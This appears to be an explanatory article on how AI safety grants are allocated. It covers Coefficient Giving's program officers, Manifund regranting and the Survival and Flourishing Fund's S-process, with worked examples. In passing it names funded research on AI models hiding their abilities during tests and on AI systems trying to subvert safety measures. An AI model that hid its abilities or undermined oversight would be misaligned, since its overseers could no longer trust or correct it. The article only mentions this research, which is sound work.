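# Four ways to allocate AI safety money: program officers, the S-process, quadratic funding and retroactive rewards

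## What does a funder of AI safety work have to decide?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it happens outside AI companies, in small nonprofits, university groups and think tanks, many of which depend on donations. A donor has to decide how to choose among them. Some donors leave the choice to professional staff. Others ask a panel of outside judges and let an algorithm combine their judgments, add money to the donations of many small donors, or wait until the work is finished and reward what turned out well. Staff and panels direct nearly all the philanthropic money in AI safety today. The largest trials of matching small donations and rewarding finished work have been around Ethereum, a public blockchain whose users rely on the same free software.

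### Why safety work needs donors

Economists call something a public good when everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety works in much the same way. A company that pays for safety measures bears the whole cost, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. Each company or country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding.

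Suppose ten companies would each gain $3 million from a method that costs $10 million to find. Together they would gain $30 million, so the method is worth finding. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so none will pay without an agreement to share the cost.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) points out that competition already pushes AI companies to fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots that invent facts. Research on rare catastrophes gives them no such advantage. Companies have a further reason not to fund exploratory research, because they must pay for it up front and rivals also benefit from the results. Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of it. That wording fits the evidence, since he has no direct measure of the shortage and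 infers it from the incentives and from a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would like insurers to pay for some of this research, but even he does not expect them to fund new techniques unrelated to their customers' existing products.

A second complication is that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note. Developers then have a private motive to pay for the work, and sharing the results freely may carry risks. Companies and governments also pay for some outside research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Donors are mostly left with the work that has no customer and no sponsor inside a company.

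### Who gives the money

The table lists every funder expected to give at least $20 million to AI safety in 2026, according to the November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund is a website where donors fund publicly posted proposals. The figures are the compiler's best guesses, based largely on public information. They cover only AI safety, and some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

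| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) | $409M | $1B | 232 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 0 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | not given | 18 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | not given | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund) | not given | $100M | not given | 12 |
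| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 88 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons (began in 2026) | $0 | $45M | 0 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | not given | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 | 2 |

Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is lower than Manifund's $409 million. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $351 million in commitments, up from $168 million in 2024, to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and building up organisations). That list does not include policy work. Manifund's figure is the sum of all the 2025 grants on the public lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). Those lists are incomplete, so neither total fully includes the other. For 2026, Coefficient says it is on track to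 commit over $1 billion in its narrower set of categories, including $352 million in August alone.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its 2025 grants to community nonprofits at $40.5 million. The table shows zero for the foundation because none of that money counts as AI safety. The $1 billion that it promised in March 2026 covers life sciences, jobs and community programs as well as AI. The $250 million in the table is an estimate, and as of November 1 the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

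Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 column and a little over half of the 2026 one. The money comes from fewer people than the number of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's funds. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. In September Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, became another exception by committing €50 million over three to seven years.

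Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI, as the OpenAI Foundation's clearly does. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would shrink most of these budgets at once. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety money would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled.

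### What a grant adds

For a donor reading a good proposal, the question "How valuable is this project?" becomes more useful with two corrections.

One concerns what would have happened anyway. A grant is counterfactual to the extent that the work would not have gone ahead without it. Suppose that a project is worth 10 on whatever scale the donor uses, that some other funder would pay for it with probability *p* if this donor did not, and that the other funder's next-best use of the money is worth 4. When the other funder would have stepped in, the donor's gift merely frees that funder's money for its next-best use. The expected value of the gift is

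*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 10.

The gift is worth the full 10 if nobody else would pay, but 5.2 if *p* is 0.8, even though the project is equally good in both cases.

A small donor can sometimes do more per dollar than a large one. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that outside donors can typically find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Some good projects fall outside what Good Ventures wants to support. Many grantees also want only a minority of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from elsewhere lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have gone to another grant. If the project yields 3 units of value per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant yields 1, the outsider's dollar adds 3 directly and another 2 by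 moving a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the project, or 5 in all. The range is therefore at least arithmetically plausible, but it is Coefficient's own judgment, made in an appeal to donors in October 2025, before spending jumped in 2026.

A funder also has to decide how much to give each project. Most projects have diminishing returns: the first $200,000 may hire the researcher with the idea, and the fifth may buy a nicer office. The donor therefore needs to compare marginal value, the value of the next dollar given what a project already has. For example, a donor might have $2 million to divide between two projects. Project A yields 90 units of value from its first million and 10 from its second, while project B yields 25 and then 15. A donor who gives everything to A, the better project overall, gets 100. A donor who considers each million separately gives one to each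 project and gets 115. The general rule is to move money between projects until the last dollar given to each does about equally well.

Estimates like these take time from people who know the field, and such people are scarce. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on how fast it can grow, and its expected giving for 2026 is already about $13 million for each person in the table. A recruiting post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, most of it held up because there are so few advisers. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but the staff column also suggests one. Much of the difference between funding designs is in whose judgment they use and how sparingly they use it.

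### Four choices, four designs

dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, sort the difficulties into when the money flows, whose preferences count and how anyone measures the results. Their concerns carry over to AI safety with small changes, as four choices.

A funder has to decide who judges the projects. Experts know more than a crowd, but there are few of them and they can all be wrong together. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on its own view that technical safety work had become more valuable, and was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding some in the meantime. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, though the comparison fits farm animal welfare better than AI safety, which has several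 other funders. Letting a crowd judge spreads the power, but dwddao and colleagues warn that its members may have little reason to study the projects they vote on.

A funder has to decide whether to have projects judged before or after the work is done. Judging afterward is easier because it doesn't require a forecast, but the judge still has to work out how much of a good outcome a given project caused, and somebody has to pay the researchers in the meantime.

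A funder has to decide what information its judges will use. They may rely on private conversations and references, written applications, the number of people who donate, or records of use. Each source leaves something out. A funder that reads only applications will miss people who never apply, and usage figures don't help with a theorem that nobody has used yet.

A funder has to decide who bears the loss if a project fails. With a grant paid in advance, the donor loses the money, but the researcher has still earned a salary. With a reward paid afterwards, the loss falls on the researcher or whoever lent the researcher money. Some projects also do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities. A judge can refuse to fund such a project in advance. Dwddao and colleagues observe that someone paying afterwards can withhold a reward but cannot impose a penalty.

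Coefficient Giving works through program officers, staff members who find, investigate and recommend grants in one field. They judge projects before the work is done, based largely on their own research, and the funder bears the loss if a project fails.

The S-process (short for "simulation process") relies on the judgment of several part-time recommenders (twelve at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026). Each recommender estimates how valuable different amounts of money would be for each applicant, and an algorithm turns these valuations into grants. The recommenders also judge before the work is done, using applications and their own knowledge, so the funder bears the risk that the work fails. Lightcone Commons runs a faster version and calls its recommenders evaluators.

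Under quadratic funding, donors judge projects by giving their own money, usually in small sums before or during the work. A sponsor adds money from a matching pool, using a formula that favours projects with many donors over those with a few rich ones. The donors and the sponsor share the loss if a project fails. Because the pattern of gifts determines the matching, one person can gain by posing as many donors (a Sybil attack). The best-known platform is Gitcoin, in the Ethereum community. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes using the same rule for safety research, with AI developers as the donors and the government as the sponsor.

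Retroactive funding pays for work once its results can be seen, so the people doing the work bear the risk of not being paid. At Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, voters called badgeholders decide the rewards based on what projects have already done.

Funders can mix these designs. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small program for research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round of grants. By the end of September 2026, it had also announced $75,000 in prizes for work already done.

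### Speculative research and defensive tools

Which funding design fits depends a good deal on the kind of project. The value of speculative safety research is uncertain and may not be visible for years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant funds this kind of research. It provides $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Counting Resolution's users after a year won't show the value of its work, and an important result may look minor at first.

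A deployable defensive tool is software, hardware or a service that protects its users now and whose use an outsider can observe. Theorem, another Coefficient grantee, builds tools to catch errors in AI-written code through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Once such a tool is on the market, a company that runs it can count the faults it finds. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. Customers and other investors may well pay for its next stage, so a donor has to ask what a grant would add.

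For many projects, a funder can see whether the work is used more easily than whether it reduces risk. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a set of tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that evaluators use to check models for cybersecurity risks before release. Evaluators' use of the tests is visible, but the tests protect people only if developers act on the results. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, did early work on safety measures that still hold when an AI system tries to subvert them. The UK AI Security Institute now pursues the same line of research, so the work has visibly been adopted, but its effect on the chance of a catastrophe is about as hard to observe as it was at the start.

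## How does a program officer decide on a grant?

Coefficient Giving leaves most of each decision to the staff member who knows the field best, usually a program officer. Senior colleagues can refuse a grant, but they mostly respond to the case the officer makes.

### From first contact to renewal

Suppose two researchers want $600,000 a year to study whether AI models hide some of their abilities during tests. Coefficient Giving may well contact them before they think of applying. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, staff identify most grantees themselves, and the process usually starts when a staff member arranges a conversation.

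Researchers whom no officer has noticed can answer a request for proposals, a public call for work on subjects the funder lists. Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, applicants first spent an hour or less on an expression of interest. Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks. Those it liked then filled in a longer form, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether an officer would investigate. Officers looked first at how the project was supposed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and at the applicant's record and judgment. Later they also considered what could go wrong, the cost and the size of the grant. Coefficient described this process as holistic and did not assign points to the criteria. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so the two researchers'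 request would have been ordinary.

An officer who likes the plan writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the plan deserves more time. Coefficient calls this stage "strong interest". It exists partly to stop applicants from spending weeks on documents for a grant the funder was never going to make. Officers often skip it for applicants from an open call and for renewals not much larger than the previous grant.

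The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex commitments. The officer asks what the researchers would do, why it would matter and what might stop them. The officer also asks what they would do with grants of different sizes, which gives a rough idea of the marginal value of the money. It is harder to find out whether somebody else would pay. An early Open Philanthropy account of the process describes a test in which the funder pays for only part of a request and sees whether other donors supply the rest.

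The officer then expands the note into a full case and sends it to the people who approve grants. They usually decide within a week or two, and sometimes ask for changes such as a narrower focus or money for another hire. Legally, their decision is only a recommendation to a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the final checks and pays, but more than 99.5% of grants Coefficient has approved at this stage have gone through. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, and 76 days for universities outside the United States. If every step ran to the slow end of its usual range, our two researchers would have waited about five and a half months from sending in the first form to receiving the money.

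Most grants come with few conditions. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports unless the law requires them, and officers typically check in by phone or online form every six months. Larger grants can have more conditions. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, the new alignment organisation, is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

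When a grant is about to run out, the officer investigates again, now with results to review. The fullest public description of this process is *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, from Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team, though the AI teams may work differently. The grantee submits a list of its main achievements, its goals for the next two years and a budget. Staff aim to start investigating at least three months before the old grant ends. If they decide against renewal, they often give one more year of funding at the same level so that the grantee can adjust.

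### Hits-based giving

None of these steps determines which projects an officer should prefer. Coefficient's approach to that choice dates from its time as Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization with Cari Tuna, suggested in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that a few enormous successes may account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as they do for much of the profit in venture capital. He was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough.

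His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. One grant would certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a donor who cares only about expected value should be indifferent.

A donor who takes the gamble should do so many times. If ten such grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty grants it falls to about 0.5%. But grants that all depend on one theory of how AI will develop are not independent, and if the theory is wrong, all fifty can fail together.

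The Open Philanthropy essay cites historical examples as evidence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admits that such a list may leave out the failures, but replies that he did not have to search far for these donors, since they would have been on most people's short lists of prominent philanthropists anyway. That only partly answers the worry, because large foundations also fund many projects that nobody remembers. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

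In the essay, Karnofsky advises officers against several habits that would be sensible elsewhere. They should not insist on strong evidence, since it usually means that somebody has already funded the work. They should know what the experts think but be ready to side with a minority of them, and they should not drop a grant because the case is too complicated to explain in public. He also expects officers to know the field deeply, including its other funders, and to consider how much harm a project could do as well as how much good. His ideal grant goes to a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. A trusted staff member proposes it and, when questioned, has already thought about everything that could go wrong.

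The trust matters because results arrive too slowly and too rarely to show who is a good officer. Suppose that each of a good officer's grants has a 10% chance of a big success, and each of a poor officer's has a 2% chance. The good officer would have ten failures in a row 35% of the time, and the poor one 82% of the time. A manager who started out thinking the officer was equally likely to be good or poor should, after ten failures, still give a 30% chance that the officer is good. In AI safety, those ten results might take a decade to come in.

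Open Philanthropy made this trust a formal rule in 2017. Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking, and be able to imagine agreeing with at least 90% of it if they knew more. The officer could spend the remaining 10% on grants that met neither test, subject to basic checks. Coefficient still gives certain senior staff a small pool for such "discretionary" grants.

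Coefficient Giving now describes its expectations more mildly than the 2016 essay did. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. In AI safety, the success it cites most readily is MATS, which trains new researchers. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project of students linked to Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Cohorts now have around 100 scholars, and MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have done so anyway, since MATS admits 4% to 7% of its applicants and so chooses people who already have good prospects, but $250,000 was a small price even after a heavy discount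 for that.

### Faster and larger in 2026

The technical AI safety team changed its methods first. In early 2025 it decided that a lack of money and people was holding the field back more than a lack of ideas. It published a detailed request for proposals with a quicker approval process, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025.

Other teams followed in 2026. After a project that spring to speed up its grantmaking, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and moved decisions closer to the officers who know each case best. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Ten years earlier, every recommendation needed sign-off from both Tuna and Karnofsky.

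Grant decisions can be fast. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, wanted to set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, whereas a typical investigation used to take one to three months. The case was probably easy in one respect, because anyone can verify a Fields Medal in a minute. The medal is weaker evidence that he can run an institute, and a longer investigation might have helped with that question. Because the grant is only an initial one, Coefficient can reassess before giving more.

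The grants have also grown. Coefficient has made most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes pandemics, since the start of 2026. Officers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch in the previous four years. The $160 million for Resolution came within weeks of the organisation's launch in June. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts that at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it was a new nonprofit.

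Coefficient Giving defends the hurry by arguing that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that a wave of new donors may arrive too. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now does more than the same money in two years. The argument is sound if the dates are roughly right. If powerful AI takes decades, or the new donors don't appear, the field will struggle to pay for the staff and offices it has added.

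It is less clear that these grants fit Karnofsky's 2016 description of a hit. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Redwood and Epoch already had years of results. The sums are large, and Resolution's research may fail entirely, but the program officers did not have to find unknown people others had missed. The MATS grant, less than a six-hundredth the size of Resolution's, was closer to what Karnofsky described.

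### What an officer can do that a vote cannot

A voting rule takes a list of projects and divides money among them. An officer can change what is on the list.

Program officers sometimes ask applicants to change a proposal. The officers who recommended the Redwood and Epoch grants had encouraged both organisations to propose bigger plans, and Coefficient wants its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and better salaries. An officer may also tell applicants to drop the weaker half of a project. Voters can give a project more or less money, but they have no simple way to offer it three times as much on the condition that it hires someone to run it.

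An officer can also learn things in private. When Karnofsky defended Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice, he pointed out that the officer in charge had formed her views over years of conversations, many of which it wasn't practical to write up. In AI safety, some of the people with the best ideas work at AI companies. They might tell an officer about a plan to leave and start something, but they are unlikely to post it on a public voting site where their employer could read it. However, outsiders cannot check reasoning that relies on private conversations. Since 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, has published basic information about almost all of its grants and written in detail about only some of them.

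The biggest difference is that an officer can help create a new organisation. Funders call this active grantmaking, as opposed to choosing among the applications they receive. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, announced in September 2026, is a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient is also sending out talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with partner organisations. It particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies.

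Berger writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that many of the funder's best grants began this way. Staff had to recruit a founder or more or less incubate the organisation, and by the time there was something to fund, the grant was far better than the weakest one they would accept. If he is right, a funder that only ranks applications will miss some of its best options without knowing it. But starting organisations takes many more hours per dollar at first, and in March Berger was prepared for Coefficient's AI giving not to rise dramatically in 2026 because of this choice. Larger grants to existing organisations and quicker approvals let giving grow very fast anyway.

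### Objections to relying on officers

The most immediate problem is that there are too few program officers. Coefficient had hoped to keep its AI governance call open indefinitely, but closed it so that staff could look for gaps in the field themselves. It also regularly competes for recruits with AI companies that could pay them millions of dollars a year.

An officer's limited time affects which grants get made as well as how many. Suppose the last dollar Coefficient spends elsewhere yields 1 unit of value, and any investigation takes an officer a month. A $250,000 grant that yields 3 units per dollar gains 2 extra units per dollar, or 500,000 in total. A $10 million grant that yields 1.2 units per dollar gains 0.2 extra units per dollar, or 2 million in total. An officer with one free month should investigate the $10 million grant, even though it does less than half as much good per dollar.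 The small applicant has to wait, even if it could have become the next MATS. Coefficient's governance call steered people who wanted less than $200,000 a year toward other funders first.

Coefficient has responded by hiring, simplifying approvals and giving more per decision. It planned to add about 70 staff across all its causes in 2026. MATS fellows can now work as junior grantmakers on its technical safety team, where they help lead investigations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. These changes let each officer move more money, but they do little for small applicants, because the quickest way to give more per decision is to make bigger grants.

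Another worry is that one funder's opinions can shape a whole field. Researchers who know what Coefficient likes have a reason to propose it, and Coefficient's mistakes spread to nearly the whole field. In his essay, Karnofsky says he would rather see many individuals pursue ideas that excite them than have a group agree beforehand on which ideas to pursue. That supports giving each officer wide discretion, but it is at least as good an argument for having several independent funders.

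Berger warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He wants to stay open to any project that is cost-effective enough, whatever strategy it follows. Coefficient also says that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches. More than $200 million of what it directed in 2025, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors make the money more secure, but they add less variety of judgment than one might think, because they often act on the advice of the same officers. The more organisations Coefficient starts itself, the harder Berger's trap will be to avoid.

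Some critics also worry that officers come from a narrow circle. Open Philanthropy was open about this. It looked for specialists with strong connections in their fields, so its officers were sometimes friends with the people best placed to receive grants. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He argued that a funder who excluded friends would miss too much, because a few projects account for most of the impact and friends who share the funder's values may well bring some of the best. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife joined the staff of MATS in December 2025. MATS is a Coefficient grantee, and its fellows now help to investigate grants.

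Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The legal team can recommend telling the approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. These rules should catch a good deal of ordinary favouritism, but they can't do much about shared assumptions, because nobody has to declare that they learned about AI risk from the same books and people as the applicant. An outsider who thought the whole approach was mistaken would be useful, but only one other person has to actively approve a grant, so such an outsider has few chances to speak.

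Grantees can become dependent on one funder. Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder, although Resolution intends to raise money from others once it has shown some success. Redwood's new grant is about $35 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its AI safety grantees in 2025, and hardly any other funder could replace it. An organisation that dependent has reason to be careful about disagreeing with its officer in public.

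Multi-year grants reduce the problem. A final year of funding, like the one the animal welfare team offers but does not guarantee, would also help. A second large funder would protect a grantee better. Until there are more large funders, a grantee can avoid growing faster than its other income, but this means turning down money that could pay for useful work.

### Regranting: one person with a budget

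Regranting keeps the individual judgment of a program officer but removes most of the organisation around it. A donor or platform gives a budget to someone it trusts, the regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund.

Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023. Regrantors can fund a proposal posted on its website or bring in a project of their own, and they don't have to write a case for a manager. Manifund estimated in July 2026 that it had moved $6 million through all its programs in 2025, in 234 grants, with about one full-time employee.

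Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,000, less than a hundredth of the average on Coefficient's public lists for 2025. The regranting program's 2025 cycle, which ran into the second quarter of 2026, gave out $2.0 million of its $2.1 million budget. The largest grant in that cycle was $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation.

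A poor program officer can misdirect tens of millions of dollars, whereas a poor regrantor can waste only a small budget that the platform need not refill. This makes it easier to try out people with no record as grantmakers. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 post, Manifund looks for taste, hustle and "dealflow", meaning a supply of promising projects that reach the person before other funders. Manifund hoped to give each person on its list $50,000 if it could raise $2 million.

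Berger doubts that regranting saves much effort, because he thinks moving grantmaking staff from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's is not necessarily more efficient. That is a fair point about hiring another foundation to do the same job, but it applies less to Manifund, because some of its regrantors would probably never take a job as a program officer. For example, Joel Becker, a past regrantor whom Manifund would like to have back, works at Anthropic. Someone like him might still spend a few evenings judging work they already understand, and the shortage of program officers makes that help valuable.

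Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. *Regranting in 2026* credits four regrantors with its initial funding, $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which went on to receive Coefficient's $160 million. The four regrantors did not decide independently. According to *Why self-fund your regranting*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, funded the proposal first, and Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money partly because of his endorsement. This helped Timaeus, because one well-informed person could quickly bring in others, but an applicant whom the first regrantor dislikes may lose several donors at once.

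The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individuals similar freedom in its speculation grants. Some officer-led grants also include regranting. Resolution's base funding, for example, includes a small budget for supporting other people's alignment research. Resolution's researchers will choose the recipients, so Coefficient's officers have delegated part of the decision to people they picked.

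## How does the S-process turn several people's judgments into grants?

The S-process gives several people money to direct, as regranting does, but they enter their priorities into one program, which works out who pays for what. Regrantors each spend their own budget, often without knowing what the others will fund. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the process was developed by Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. The program simulates the grants, so recommenders and donors can change an input and see how the grants would change before any money moves.

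### From curves to grants

Each recommender draws a marginal value function for every applicant they might want to fund. In its basic form the curve has three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the shape of the line between those points. If *v* is the value of the first dollar, *m* the amount at which the value reaches zero, and *g* the money the project already has, a straight line puts the value of the next dollar at

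*v* × (1 − *g*/*m*).

Recommenders don't have to agree on a scale, as long as each uses their own consistently. If one of them multiplied all their numbers by ten, the grants would be the same, because the program compares each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers.

The algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn it spends a small amount, typically $1,000, from one person's simulated budget on the project that ranks highest on that person's curves, given how much each project has already received from anyone. It stops when the budgets run out.

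Here is an invented example with two recommenders, A and B, who each direct $300,000. All the curves are straight lines.

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first-dollar value | 10 (zero at $400,000) | 5 (zero at $400,000) | 0 |
| B's first-dollar value | 0 | 2 (zero at $400,000) | 8 (zero at $200,000) |

If A and B decide without knowing each other's choices, A gives about $233,000 to X and $67,000 to Y, so that the next dollar to either is worth the same to A. B gives $167,000 to Z and $133,000 to Y. Y ends up with $200,000, so its next dollar is now worth only 2.5 to A, while X's is worth more than 4, and A would regret having given to Y.

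In the simulation, A starts by funding X and B starts by funding Z. Once Z has $150,000, its next dollar is worth 2 to B, the same as Y's first dollar, so B begins giving mostly to Y. A keeps funding X until X has $240,000 and its next dollar is worth 4 to A. By then B has given Y $80,000, which lowers the value of Y's next dollar to 4 for A as well, so A starts dividing money between X and Y. When both budgets run out, X has about $277,000, Y $154,000 and Z $169,000.

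A has paid about $23,000 toward Y instead of $67,000 and spent the difference on X. This outcome is better than the blind one by A's curves but slightly worse by B's, because Y lost $46,000 and Z gained less than $3,000. Sharing information prevents gifts that somebody regrets, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

In a real round, donors set the recommenders' budgets by drawing the same kind of curve for each recommender, instead of splitting the money equally as the example assumed. If a donor with $600,000 values A's first dollar at 10 and B's at 6, and both curves reach zero at $1 million, A directs $475,000 and B $125,000. The grants are then about $292,000 for X, $183,000 for Y and $125,000 for Z.

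### Discussion and the donor's last word

Recommenders use early runs of the simulation to decide what to debate. In the 2023 round, they chose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many options as they like. They then discussed the applicants, redrew their curves and reran the simulation until they finalized their inputs at the last meeting.

Some disagreements aren't worth a meeting because resolving them wouldn't change the grants. If B decided that X's first dollar was worth 3, the grants would stay the same, because A would already have given X so much that B wouldn't add anything. But if B convinced A that Y's first dollar was worth only 2, A would give Y nothing, and the final grants would be $300,000 to X and $133,000 to Y.

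Discussion can also show recommenders that their curves don't mean what they think. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round describes a colleague whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million. After the two discussed this, the colleague redrew the curves to show that some applicants could make good use of more money.

Donors make the final decision on amounts, and they can also make grants that the S-process did not endorse. In 2023 the S-process recommended $223,000 for a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to which Tallinn had already given $1 million on his own. The overall budget and each recommender's share are not fixed until the end of the round, so the recommenders are in effect competing for the donor's trust. A program officer at a foundation has usually earned that trust before looking at a particular grant.

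### One champion is enough

The S-process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). This is because recommenders take turns spending on their own favourites and don't need anyone else's agreement.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each recommender decides blind | $233,000 | $200,000 | $167,000 | $0 |
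| Recommenders take turns (S-process) | $277,000 | $154,000 | $169,000 | $0 |
| One budget follows the average of the two curves | $269,000 | $213,000 | $118,000 | $0 |
| Both recommenders must approve | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The last rule funds only Y, which is neither recommender's first choice, until neither sees any value in giving it more. Averaging is less extreme but still takes money from Z, the smaller of the two favourites.

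One argument for relying on champions is that a zero can mean either that a recommender studied a project and found it worthless or that they did not study it. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replying to *SFF is very suboptimal*, said that recommenders in 2026 had to skim all of the roughly 200 applications but form opinions on only 50. If six recommenders each picked 50 at random, an application would have about an 82% chance of being studied by at least one of them and less than a 4% chance of being studied by a majority. In practice, recommenders choose by interest and reputation, so more of them study famous applicants and probably fewer study obscure ones. A rule that required a majority would therefore mostly fund well-known organisations.

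The other argument, from Karnofsky, is that the best grant may go to someone whose approach few people appreciate. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which one panel of three recommenders accounted for $1,561,000 and another panel of six for $46,000. Conflicts of interest also do less harm in a system that relies on champions, because when one recommender has to stay out of a decision, the others can still champion the applicant.

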